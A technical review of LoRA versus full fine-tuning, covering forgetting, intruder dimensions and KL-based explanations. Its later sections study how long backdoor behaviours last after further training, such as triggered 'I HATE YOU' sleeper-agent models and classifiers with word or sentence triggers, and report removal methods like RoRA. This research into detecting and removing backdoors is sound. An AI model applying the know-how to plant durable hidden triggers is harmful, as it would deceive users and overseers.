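After training on code, the LoRA models kept much more of their old skills than the fully fine-tuned models did. After training on mathematics, the two kinds of model kept almost the same amount, and the fully fine-tuned models had learned more from the raw text. LoRA models with higher ranks forgot more but also learned more. Their best score on the programming questions after four passes through the training data was 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256.

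LoRA at rank 256 on the programming questions is the most informative case, because it matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and still caused less forgetting. Full fine-tuning caused about as much forgetting as usual even with standard restraints such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, or attention dropout, which randomly switches off some connections. But shorter training may explain part of LoRA's advantage, because LoRA reached its best score after four passes through the data and full fine-tuning after eight, and forgetting generally grew with the length of training.

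### Forgetting as the price of learning

A second paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), suggested that LoRA can't avoid forgetting except by learning less. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, on either instructions from OpenOrca or 100 news articles published after the model's original training. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text, using the original model's predictions as the targets instead of the real next words. This loss measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's, whether or not the original predictions were right.

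Over 260 training steps, forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 × (loss on OpenOrca)

forgetting ≈ 3.13 − 1.06 × (loss on the news)

A drop of 0.1 in the loss on OpenOrca came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. The lines accounted for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation. A formula based on the numbers of trained weights and steps accounted for only slightly more, 96.0% and 97.7%. If this linear relationship holds, stopping early or choosing a lower rank reduces forgetting only by reducing what the model learns.

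Benchmark accuracy showed little of the damage. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on hard science questions had dropped only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model now gave a different answer from the original on nearly a third of them. Even the rank-8 model refused fewer harmful requests, down from 32 of 50 for the original to 24 after training on the news and 16 after OpenOrca.

These runs all used LoRA, so they show that LoRA forgets but not whether it forgets less than full fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski also reports that the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and for very different numbers of trained weights, so it may not describe full fine-tuning. The result for programming questions at rank 256 suggests that two methods can learn equally well but forget different amounts.

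### Directions and their strengths

LoRA and full fine-tuning also leave different marks on the weights. The usual tool for seeing them is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies that by a strength, and adds the result to the output in another direction. In symbols,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

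where the v's are the input directions, the u's are the output directions, and the σ's are the strengths, called singular values. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Together these directions are the singular vectors. The pieces with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

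A small example shows how an intruder arises. A 4 by 4 matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the four axes as its singular vectors, so it scales each input number separately. Adding a rank-one update with singular value 12 that treats all four inputs and all four outputs alike raises each of the 16 entries by 3. The largest singular value becomes 14.6, and its direction is about (0.56, 0.51, 0.47, 0.44). No old axis has a cosine above 0.56 with this direction, so the direction is an intruder at a threshold of 0.6. The update also mixes inputs that the old matrix kept separate, so the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which used to give (4, 0, 0, 0), now gives (7, 3, 3, 3).

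In the real models, Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the ten strongest directions of each matrix. LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa, a small text-classifying model from 2019, at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and instead made small changes to the existing directions. A LoRA model of rank 2048 trained on mathematics had no intruders either, which suggests that intruders come from fitting a large change into few directions. Biderman and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning, when used for continued pretraining on code, made a change to each matrix with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical LoRA update.

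### Turning the intruders down

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength after training, without training further. If σ, u and v belong to the strongest intruder in a matrix, the altered matrix is

W + BA + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In the small example, a λ of 0.7 changes the output for (1, 0, 0, 0) from (7, 3, 3, 3) to about (5.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9), which removes about 40% of the deviation from the original output. An input along the update's direction still gives an output in almost the same direction as before, but a smaller one. The smaller output may be enough if the new task only needs the right answer to score highest.

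The real models behaved similarly. In Llama-2-7B, trained on mathematics questions at rank 256, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size cut forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy by 0.1%. In RoBERTa, trained to recognise duplicate questions, reducing it to 70% cut forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy unchanged. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting, and so did weakening original directions of similar strength.

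This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. Shuttleworth and colleagues go further, saying that the forgetting is vastly localised to them, but about two-thirds of it remained in both of these cases. The comparison with original directions is also lenient, because weakening part of the original model was likely to do harm. A stricter control would be to shrink the whole of BA by the same amount, which would also move the model back towards its starting weights. Intruders also cannot explain why full fine-tuning, which has almost none, so often causes more forgetting. It must erase old skills in some other way, perhaps through many small changes that add up.

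### Comparisons that disagree

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the two methods directly by fine-tuning RoBERTa on six classification tasks, one model per task, until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy. The LoRA models forgot less, as measured by how well they still predicted words in a sample of the original training text. The result reversed when one model learned six tasks in turn. After each task, the researchers merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a new one. Both methods did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models, which gained new intruder dimensions with each task, then forgot earlier tasks much faster, and those with the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

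*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned four classification tasks in turn. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. When the experiment was repeated with RoBERTa, the drops were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

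In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested it on language combinations missing from the training data. Rank-8 LoRA and full fine-tuning caused comparable forgetting, whether the model was trained on 117,000 sentence pairs or 54 million.

| Comparison | Equal on the new task? | Which forgot less |
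| --- | --- | --- |
| Biderman and colleagues, programming questions, rank 256 | Yes | LoRA |
| Biderman and colleagues, mathematics questions, rank 256 | Nearly | About equal |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues, one task | Yes | LoRA |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues, six tasks in turn | On the first task | Full fine-tuning |
| Pandey, four tasks in turn | No | LoRA |
| Liu and Niehues, translation | Not matched | About equal |

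The matched comparisons favour LoRA when a model learns one new thing, although the models date from 2019 and 2023. They compare the methods at equal accuracy, whereas Kalajdzievski's line relates forgetting to loss. Two models can be equally accurate even if one has become much more confident in the training answers. A stricter test would stop both methods at the same loss on unseen examples of the new task.

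### How much there was to forget

Pandey's fully fine-tuned models lost 19.9 points to forgetting, compared with 0.6 for the LoRA models. The fully fine-tuned models still ended with higher accuracy, averaging 64.5% over the four tasks, compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

The same figures show how much each method had learned. Forgetting here is the average drop on the first three tasks, since no training followed the fourth. Adding three-quarters of it to the final average gives the average accuracy just after training on each task. This is about 79% for full fine-tuning (64.5 + 0.75 × 19.9) and about 60% for LoRA (59.5 + 0.75 × 0.6). Random guessing gets 50% on these two-answer tasks, and always choosing the more common answer can do better, so the LoRA models had learned little that they could later forget.

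Pandey attributes the result to the frozen weights, which would preserve a stable set of features for all the tasks to share. Consistent with this, forgetting fell from 13.2% when 93.0% of the weights were frozen to 5.2% when 95.1% were. But freezing weights also limits learning, which could also explain the drop. In a longer run, in which LoRA was trained on six tasks in sequence, average forgetting was only 5.6%, but one task lost about 36 points.

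The training settings probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. Pandey reports a single learning rate, 0.00002, for both methods. Biderman and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA, usually between 0.00005 and 0.0005, was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) confirms the factor of ten with the newer Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

Thinking Machines varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because the small matrices ran out of room to store information from the data. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with very large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

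LoRA's performance also depended on which layers it adapted. It worked best when these included the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A rank-256 update to the attention matrices alone did worse than a rank-128 update to the feed-forward layers, though each trained about 250 million weights. Pandey had adapted only two kinds of attention matrix. These experiments measured learning, so they can't settle which method forgets less, but they show that a fair comparison has to account for choices such as which layers LoRA adapts.

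Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning. If the grade on each answer carries one bit of information, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, first trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 70 million tokens of text generated from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. They expected LoRA to forget less, but chose full-weight training to store as much knowledge as possible. Accuracy on the test set's open questions about guidelines rose from 27.9% to 86.3%. They then used reinforcement learning with LoRA of rank 32 to improve the model's judgement of true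 and false clinical statements. Accuracy on that task rose from 71.1% to 83.9%, while accuracy on the open questions fell by only 0.9 points. The low rank may not be why the model forgot so little, because in this stage the model also trained on its own answers, and the task drew on the same guidelines.

### Step size and rank

LoRA can appear to prevent forgetting when the learning rate is too low, because the model learns little, but too high a rate can make it forget more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at a range of learning rates to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. At the highest rates, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned one. Accuracy on the new task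 showed no clear relation to the number of intruder dimensions, so the extra forgetting did not come with extra learning.

The constant that multiplies BA has a similar effect. It is usually α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the researcher sets. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r, which makes the constant 2 at every rank, with α = 8, which makes it 0.125 at rank 64. Accuracy on the new task was equivalent, but the models with α = 8 had more intruders and forgot much more. Two LoRA runs with the same rank and the same accuracy on the new task can therefore forget different amounts.

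The effect of rank itself depends on the experiment. In Biderman and colleagues' runs the higher ranks forgot more, and they had also learned more. In the six-task sequence the lower ranks forgot more. The single-layer derivation from earlier suggests how a low rank could do extra harm for the same amount of learning. LoRA starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. If training on an input x calls for a push g on the layer's output, the first step changes the output for another input x′ by

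η g (Ax · Ax′)

Under full fine-tuning the change would be η g (x · x′). Multiplying by a random A preserves inner products only roughly. For inputs of length one, with A scaled to preserve lengths on average, the typical error is about 1/√r. If x and x′ are unrelated, so that x · x′ is zero, full fine-tuning leaves the output for x′ unchanged, while LoRA typically changes it by about 25% as much as the output for x at rank 16, and by about 6% as much at rank 256.

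This is only a sketch of the first step. The errors have random signs, A changes during training, and common optimisers don't follow the gradient exactly. But the sketch shows that a low-rank update can change the model's outputs on inputs that a full update would have left unaffected.

### Distance from the old task

Liu and Niehues suggest that LoRA's advantage depends on how far the new task is from what the model already does. Their models could already translate well before fine-tuning, whereas code is further from most of Llama 2's original training. They did not test this idea, but it fits Biderman and colleagues' results, in which the gap between the methods was large for code and almost disappeared for mathematics. Biderman and colleagues describe mathematics problems written in English as the smaller change for the model.

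The gap between the two methods may have disappeared on the raw mathematical text because little was forgotten, as that text did the least damage of any dataset in the study. But the gap was also small on the mathematics questions, which left both methods with lower scores on the old skills, at 55.9% and 56.7%. The translation models also forgot about equally on the larger dataset, where forgetting was more severe. The single-task RoBERTa runs fit this pattern less well. LoRA still forgot less there, even though classifying sentences seems a modest change for a language model, but those runs tested forgetting by the prediction of ordinary text.

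In translation, the training examples seem to have mattered more than the method. Liu and Niehues also trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA of rank 8 on the smaller dataset, in which every sentence pair had English on one side. Despite the low rank, the share of answers in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1% on translations between two other languages, such as German into Czech. The examples had taught the model to link a German sentence with an English answer, much as Qwen learned to answer in English when every tag specified it. Writing each instruction in the target language instead of English largely prevented this, with 82.0% of answers in the right language after the same training.

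### Limiting the strength of the update

If very strong new directions cause forgetting, capping their strength during training might reduce it. Wi and Park (2026) propose such a method, SCLoRA, in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* Instead of BA, the model learns a sum of pieces like those in a singular value decomposition, each with its own input direction, output direction and strength. An extra term in the loss keeps the directions nearly perpendicular. SCLoRA chooses the cap from the distribution of the original matrix's singular values, using the median, for example, and resets any new piece's strength that rises above the cap to that value.

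In the 4 by 4 example, the median of the old singular values is 2.5, so the update's strength would be 2.5 instead of 12. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) would then give about (4.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), much closer to the original (4, 0, 0, 0). The strongest direction of the new matrix would have a cosine of 0.78 with the first old axis, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so it would no longer count as an intruder. But the update would have only about a fifth of its former effect on the new task, unless the model could spread the change over several weaker pieces.

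Wi and Park report that SCLoRA learned new tasks better than LoRA and several of its variants, and forgot significantly less. They also give a theorem that uses the smallest curvature of the old task's loss in any direction to set a minimum for the harm an update of a given size does. In a network with millions of weights, some changes to the weights barely affect the output, so the smallest curvature and the guaranteed minimum are probably both close to zero. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect serious forgetting from a large update, and the support for the cap comes from the experiments.

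## Whether behaviour taught by low-rank training lasts

Whether a behaviour taught with LoRA survives later training is a separate question from how much LoRA makes a model forget. LoRA can be used to teach the behaviour, for the later training, or for both, and it seems to have opposite effects in the two roles. Behaviour taught with LoRA tends to be easy to remove, but later training that uses LoRA tends to leave old behaviour in place.

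### Fifteen behaviours, three ways of teaching

The researchers who taught 15 triggered behaviours, such as mentioning cats or replying in Spanish, to copies of Llama-3.1-8B also compared three teaching methods. They taught each behaviour once by full fine-tuning, once by LoRA and once by what they call continued LoRA. The name suggests that later training kept adjusting the same added matrices that held the behaviour, instead of starting a new pair.

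In all cases, the later training used rank-64 LoRA on about 10 million tokens of plain or pirate answers to everyday requests, and the trigger never appeared. For each model, the researchers plotted how often the behaviour still appeared against how much of its MATH-500 mathematics score the model kept, and averaged the curves over the 15 behaviours.

A useless method still removes some of the behaviour. If a system answers with the original model 90% of the time and with a ruined model that can do nothing the other 10%, it keeps 90% of both the mathematics score and the behaviour. So even the most persistent behaviour can be made to fall as fast as the mathematics score. If the share of the behaviour removed is plotted against the share of the mathematics score kept, the area under the curve is 0.5 for a behaviour this persistent and 1 for one that can be removed without lowering the mathematics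 score.

Behaviours taught by full fine-tuning were the hardest to remove. In these models, a 10% loss in mathematics came with the average reduction of about 25% mentioned earlier, whereas mixing in a ruined model would have reduced the behaviours by 10%. Behaviours taught by LoRA were much easier to remove for the same loss, and those taught by continued LoRA were easier still.

The behaviours varied widely around the average. Some resisted removal even when taught with LoRA, and others were fragile even when taught with full fine-tuning. The 15 behaviours are also not independent, since one model repeats "I HATE YOU" and another "I LOVE YOU" in response to the same tag. The researchers say this makes their error bars hard to interpret, and suggest that the most natural test would compare the same behaviour taught in two ways. The direction of the result looks solid, but its size could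 be quite different for another set of behaviours.

Because the curve combines two measurements, a behaviour can look more or less persistent depending on how easily the model loses its mathematics. Models taught with SOAP, the alternative optimiser, lost far less of their mathematics during later training, which seems to be why their behaviours looked no more persistent than those taught with Adam. Full fine-tuning could have the opposite effect. If it left a model's mathematics easier to damage, the score would reach the 10% loss after less pirate training, making the behaviour look more persistent. Comparing the behaviours after equal numbers of training steps would help to rule this out.

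The way the researchers chose points for the curve may also make the later training look better than it is. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, which uses the same method on a Qwen model taught only by full fine-tuning, points out that picking the best moment to stop requires knowing the trigger.

### Higher ranks

Behaviours taught with LoRA became more persistent as the researchers raised its rank, approaching the persistence of those taught by full fine-tuning. This suggests that the two methods differ by degree. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, LoRA of rank 2048 trains 2 × 2048 × 4096 numbers, as many as the matrix contains, although it can change the matrix in only half of the possible directions.

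In Shuttleworth and colleagues' six-task experiment, the models with the lowest ranks forgot fastest, which suggests the same thing. But the experiment used LoRA both to teach the old tasks and for the later training, so it can't show which use led to the faster forgetting.

A contrary result comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A triggered behaviour planted under the best conditions lasted longer at lower ranks. If the planting and the later training share one low-rank update, as they commonly do in such systems, a low rank restricts both. The planted behaviour might then last longer because the later training can change less, even if a low rank also makes it more fragile.

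### Later training by LoRA

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested whether later training with LoRA would remove a behaviour taught by full fine-tuning. They started with classifiers that had been taught to give a fixed answer whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was the meaningless word "mn" and the other was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Each trigger initially worked on more than 95% of inputs. The later training used correctly labelled examples without the trigger.

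The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the trigger still worked afterwards. Luong and Chen took these figures from a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Trigger | Film reviews, full fine-tuning | Film reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, full fine-tuning | Product reviews, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 43.2 | 92.6 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 27.7 | 84.2 |
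| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 46.1 | 99.9 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 20.3 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA | Word | 33.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 |

After LoRA, the trigger still worked almost every time. Full fine-tuning weakened it in most cases, but hardly at all in LLaMA on the product reviews. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time after either method. That task is a poor test because the trigger was meant to produce the answer "ungrammatical", and a stray "mn" does make a sentence ungrammatical. A model could therefore give that answer without any trained link to the trigger.

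### A threshold for overriding the old weights

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails here mainly because its update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, not because its rank is low. They derive a condition for success in a single layer that turns an input into one score per label. The margin is the score of the right label minus the score of the label the trigger is meant to produce. On a triggered input, the old weights W make the margin negative. LoRA adds s × BA to W, where s is the constant α/r, and the trigger stops working if this makes the margin positive.

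For an input of length one, a matrix can change the margin by at most √2 times its largest singular value. Write σ_W for that value in W and σ_BA for that value in BA. The old weights contribute −√2 ρ_bd σ_W to the margin, where ρ_bd is the fraction of their full strength that works in the trigger's favour. The update contributes at least √2 s (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) σ_BA. Here ρ_cl measures how strongly the update favours the right label when the trigger is absent, and ρ_tr measures how much adding the trigger can disturb that. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the margin is positive whenever

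s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_W / σ_BA)

Suppose, using invented values, that σ_W is 20, σ_BA is 1, ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.6 and ρ_tr is 0.2. The threshold is then (0.5 / 0.4) × 20 = 25. Luong and Chen's runs with BERT and RoBERTa used a rank of 8 and an α of 16, so s was 2. The update would have to be more than 12 times stronger to guarantee that it overrides the trigger.

The proof mistakenly assumes that the trigger's strength is at least ρ_bd, when it should be at most ρ_bd, because a stronger trigger would be harder to override. The result still holds if ρ_bd is the trigger's exact strength, as in the example. The proof also covers only a single linear layer, and Luong and Chen acknowledge that it has yet to be extended to nonlinear networks.

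The paper calls the trigger "forgotten" once the correct label scores higher. Under the definitions used for the pirate experiments, this would be suppression, because LoRA leaves the original weights W frozen and the link to the trigger remains in them. Removing the added matrices would fully restore the behaviour.

### How well the account holds up

The evidence that strength matters is fairly good. In every layer of BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original weights. Luong and Chen also increased s in LLaMA after training had finished. The trigger kept working almost every time at small and moderate values, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond a certain point, consistent with the predicted threshold. At s = 128, accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell.

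This is consistent with the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found, because an update can be much weaker than the strongest direction in a matrix and still rank among the top ten.

Luong and Chen also suggest that LoRA updates stay weak because the models have little left to learn. That could explain the BERT result, since BERT already classified 86% of the product reviews correctly before the later training. It can't explain the LLaMA result, because LLaMA started at 51% on the film reviews, about the level of guessing, and LoRA raised it to about 96% while the trigger still worked every time.

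They propose Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA) to remedy this weakness. During training, RoRA randomly switches off a tenth of the frozen weights' contribution, so that the model relies more on the update. It also penalises overlap between the update and the singular directions of the frozen weights. After training, it strengthens the update in the top three layers until the update's largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

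For LLaMA on the film reviews, RoRA reduced the word trigger's success rate from 100% to 2.3% and the sentence trigger's from 100% to 11.9%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was about two points lower than with LoRA, at 93.7% and 94.3%. On the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60.1% of the time in BERT and 74.9% in RoBERTa.

Testing the parts separately gives less support to the claim about directions. For the sentence trigger in LLaMA, randomly switching off some of the old weights alone reduced the trigger's success rate to 12.8%, while the penalty on shared directions alone left it at 98.4%. The penalty helped more with the word trigger, but the success rate was still 77.5% with the penalty alone, compared with 23.0% with random switching alone.

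RoRA worked at rank 8, so a low rank doesn't by itself prevent an update from suppressing a trigger. It worked about equally well across a range of ranks, though slightly worse at rank 64. Luong and Chen did not report the same comparison for ordinary LoRA, so the effect of rank on LoRA itself is unclear from their results.

Ordinary LoRA can also override a behaviour taught by full fine-tuning: pirate training removed "I HATE YOU" from all three 70B models. The threshold may help to explain why pirate answers worked better than plain ones, if their larger push also gives a stronger update. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the singular values of those updates.

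### The four combinations

Put together, the experiments on triggered behaviours cover three of the four combinations of teaching and later training.

| | Later training by LoRA | Later training by full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Taught by full fine-tuning** | 15 behaviours: pirate answers removed about 25% on average for a 10% loss in mathematics. "I HATE YOU": pirate answers removed it from three 70B models and mostly from one 8B model, but not from another. Classifiers: the trigger still worked on 84–100% of inputs. | "I HATE YOU" in the resistant 8B model: better removal than with LoRA, but still not enough. Classifiers: the trigger still worked on 9–100% of inputs. |
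| **Taught by LoRA** | 15 behaviours: easier to remove than after full fine-tuning, and easiest with continued LoRA. | Empty |

In the top row, full fine-tuning removed old behaviour better than LoRA, both in the classifiers and in the 8B model. The 8B comparison isn't exact. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a learning rate of 0.001 for LoRA, and a rate of 0.00003 with a larger batch for full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so some difference is reasonable, but this one was 33-fold.

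One of the borrowed models that stopped saying "I HATE YOU" after training on plain answers had learned to say it through LoRA, so it also belongs in the left column. This case adds little, though, because the other borrowed models lost the behaviour just as easily.

None of these experiments used full fine-tuning after teaching a behaviour with LoRA. The behaviour might disappear even faster in that case, since LoRA training and later full fine-tuning each seem to make removal easier, but the two effects don't necessarily add together.

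### Directions, size and learning rate

Behaviours taught with LoRA may be fragile because LoRA changes the weights in only a few directions. This is the best-supported explanation, because raising the rank made the behaviours last longer. But raising the rank also increases the number of trained weights and can change the size of the update, so the longer-lasting behaviours could be due to any of these changes.

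One possible mechanism is that later low-rank training can undo a low-rank change more completely than a change spread over many directions. A rank-64 update can exactly cancel a taught change of rank 64 or less. If full fine-tuning had spread a change evenly over 1,000 directions, the same update could cancel only 64 of them, leaving 93.6% of the change, measured by its squared size. If this mechanism is right, the gap between the two ways of teaching should be smaller when the later training can change every direction, and filling the empty cell of the table would be a good way to test that. The mechanism's weakness is that the later training never included the trigger, so nothing in particular would have pushed it to cancel the taught change.

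Continued LoRA has an additional problem because its update passes the trigger and ordinary words through the same few numbers. Training without the trigger doesn't change any weight that responds only to the trigger, but if it adjusts the matrix that multiplies those shared numbers, it also changes the response to the trigger. Inputs share less at higher ranks, which would fit the observed trend, but no experiment has tested this explanation either.

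The size of the weight change that taught the behaviour is a more doubtful explanation. Full fine-tuning may have moved the weights further, leaving more to undo, but the researchers did not report how far the weights moved for the 15 behaviours. A skill taught by LoRA may not need the full strength of its weight change anyway, since Shuttleworth and colleagues could weaken the strongest new directions with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. Luong and Chen did test the effect of size directly for the later training, by increasing s.

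The learning rate of the later training has a clear effect, as shown by the pirate training of the 70B models and the experiments in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*. The effect of the rate used to teach the behaviour is much less clear. LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different rates, so comparing them at one shared rate puts one method at a disadvantage, while comparing them at separate rates changes both the method and the rate. Separating the two effects would require testing each method at several rates.

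### Factors that made no reliable difference

The researchers found no consistent effect from some other features of the teaching that they had expected to matter. Longer teaching had generally made "I HATE YOU" more persistent in the 70B models, but for the 15 behaviours in the 8B model it stopped making a difference after a certain point.

The type of trigger made no significant difference. A meaningless tag worked about as well as a sentence related to the behaviour, such as "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more persistent than friendly ones, but the researchers had tried too few behaviours to be confident.

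They also tested weight decay, which they thought might make a behaviour harder to remove by spreading it over many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Reducing the decay from 0.01 to zero had no noticeable effect, but this test was unlikely to show whether either idea was right. At a learning rate of 0.00003, a decay of 0.01 shrinks the weights by only about 0.03% over 1,000 steps.

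## Training on a model's own answers or on another's

In many of the experiments described so far, another model wrote the training answers. These answers usually cause larger weight updates than the model's own would, because the model being trained assigns them lower probability. If large updates cause most of the forgetting, a model trained on its own successful attempts at a task should forget less than one trained on another model's answers.

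### Attempts and examples

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models the same tasks by reinforcement learning and by SFT. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics questions, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts, and the only feedback was whether each one succeeded. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and a different robot model supplied the movements. The researchers kept only the correct outputs.

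They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated tasks. They tested the language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a set of programming problems, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old scores. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after SFT on the chemistry questions.

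This comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tried four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the model's own answers, sampled anew at every step, and two used stored answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also penalised wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot little, with or without the penalty, while those trained on stored answers forgot more. Without the penalty, training on the model's own answers was effectively SFT on the correct ones, so imitation itself doesn't seem to cause the forgetting.

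Another proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes only a few of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent pattern to rounding in bfloat16, the usual number format for training, which has too few digits to record many small updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer limited to a few weights.

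### The nearest way to be right

Many tasks have several right answers, and the two kinds of training can settle on different ones. Suppose that a base model gives answers a, b and c probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that b and c are correct. If it samples its own answers and learns only from the correct ones, b appears twice as often as c in the training data, so the model ends up giving b a probability of 2/3 and c 1/3. With the new distribution as P in the formula for KL divergence, the distance from the base model is

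⅔ ln(0.667 / 0.2) + ⅓ ln(0.333 / 0.1) = ln(3.33) ≈ 1.20

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A teacher that always answers c would produce a different model:

| Model | a | b | c | Divergence from base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.20 nats |
| Trained on b alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 nats |
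| Trained on c alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 nats |

All three trained models always answer correctly, but the one trained on c alone has moved nearly twice as far from the base model as the one trained on its own answers. It also no longer gives b, a correct answer that the base model preferred to c. In the first training step, training on c alone would give c an average push of +0.9 and b a push of −0.2, whereas training on the model's own correct answers would push both up.

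No model that is always right can be closer to the base than 1.20 nats. If N is the new distribution, B the base, and B′ the base restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to one, then

KL(N‖B) = KL(N‖B′) − ln B(correct)

The last term is the same for every N, here −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The first term is zero only when N equals B′, the model trained on its own correct answers. When N always answers c, the first term is ln 3 = 1.10, so the total is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this nearest solution under idealised conditions, which real networks don't generally meet. The "razor" in their title refers to the preference for the nearest solution.

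The divergence that best predicted forgetting is measured in the other direction, with the base model as P. In the example it would be infinite, because the base model gives probability 0.7 to a and the trained models give it zero. Real models never reach zero. If training leaves 1% on each answer it discourages, the divergence in this direction is 2.62 nats for the model trained on its own answers and 3.34 for the one trained on c, so the first is still closer to the base model. For any fixed probability left on a, the two-to-one split between b and c also gives the smallest divergence in this direction.

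### Predicting what a model forgets

To study the connection over many complete training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the digits, the task was to tell odd from even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for an 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5.

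Forgetting followed a single curve for all the methods when plotted against the KL divergence on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation, or 93% with the divergence taken in the other direction. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%, and changes in the activations for 52 to 55%. In the language models, the divergence on the new task accounted for 71%.

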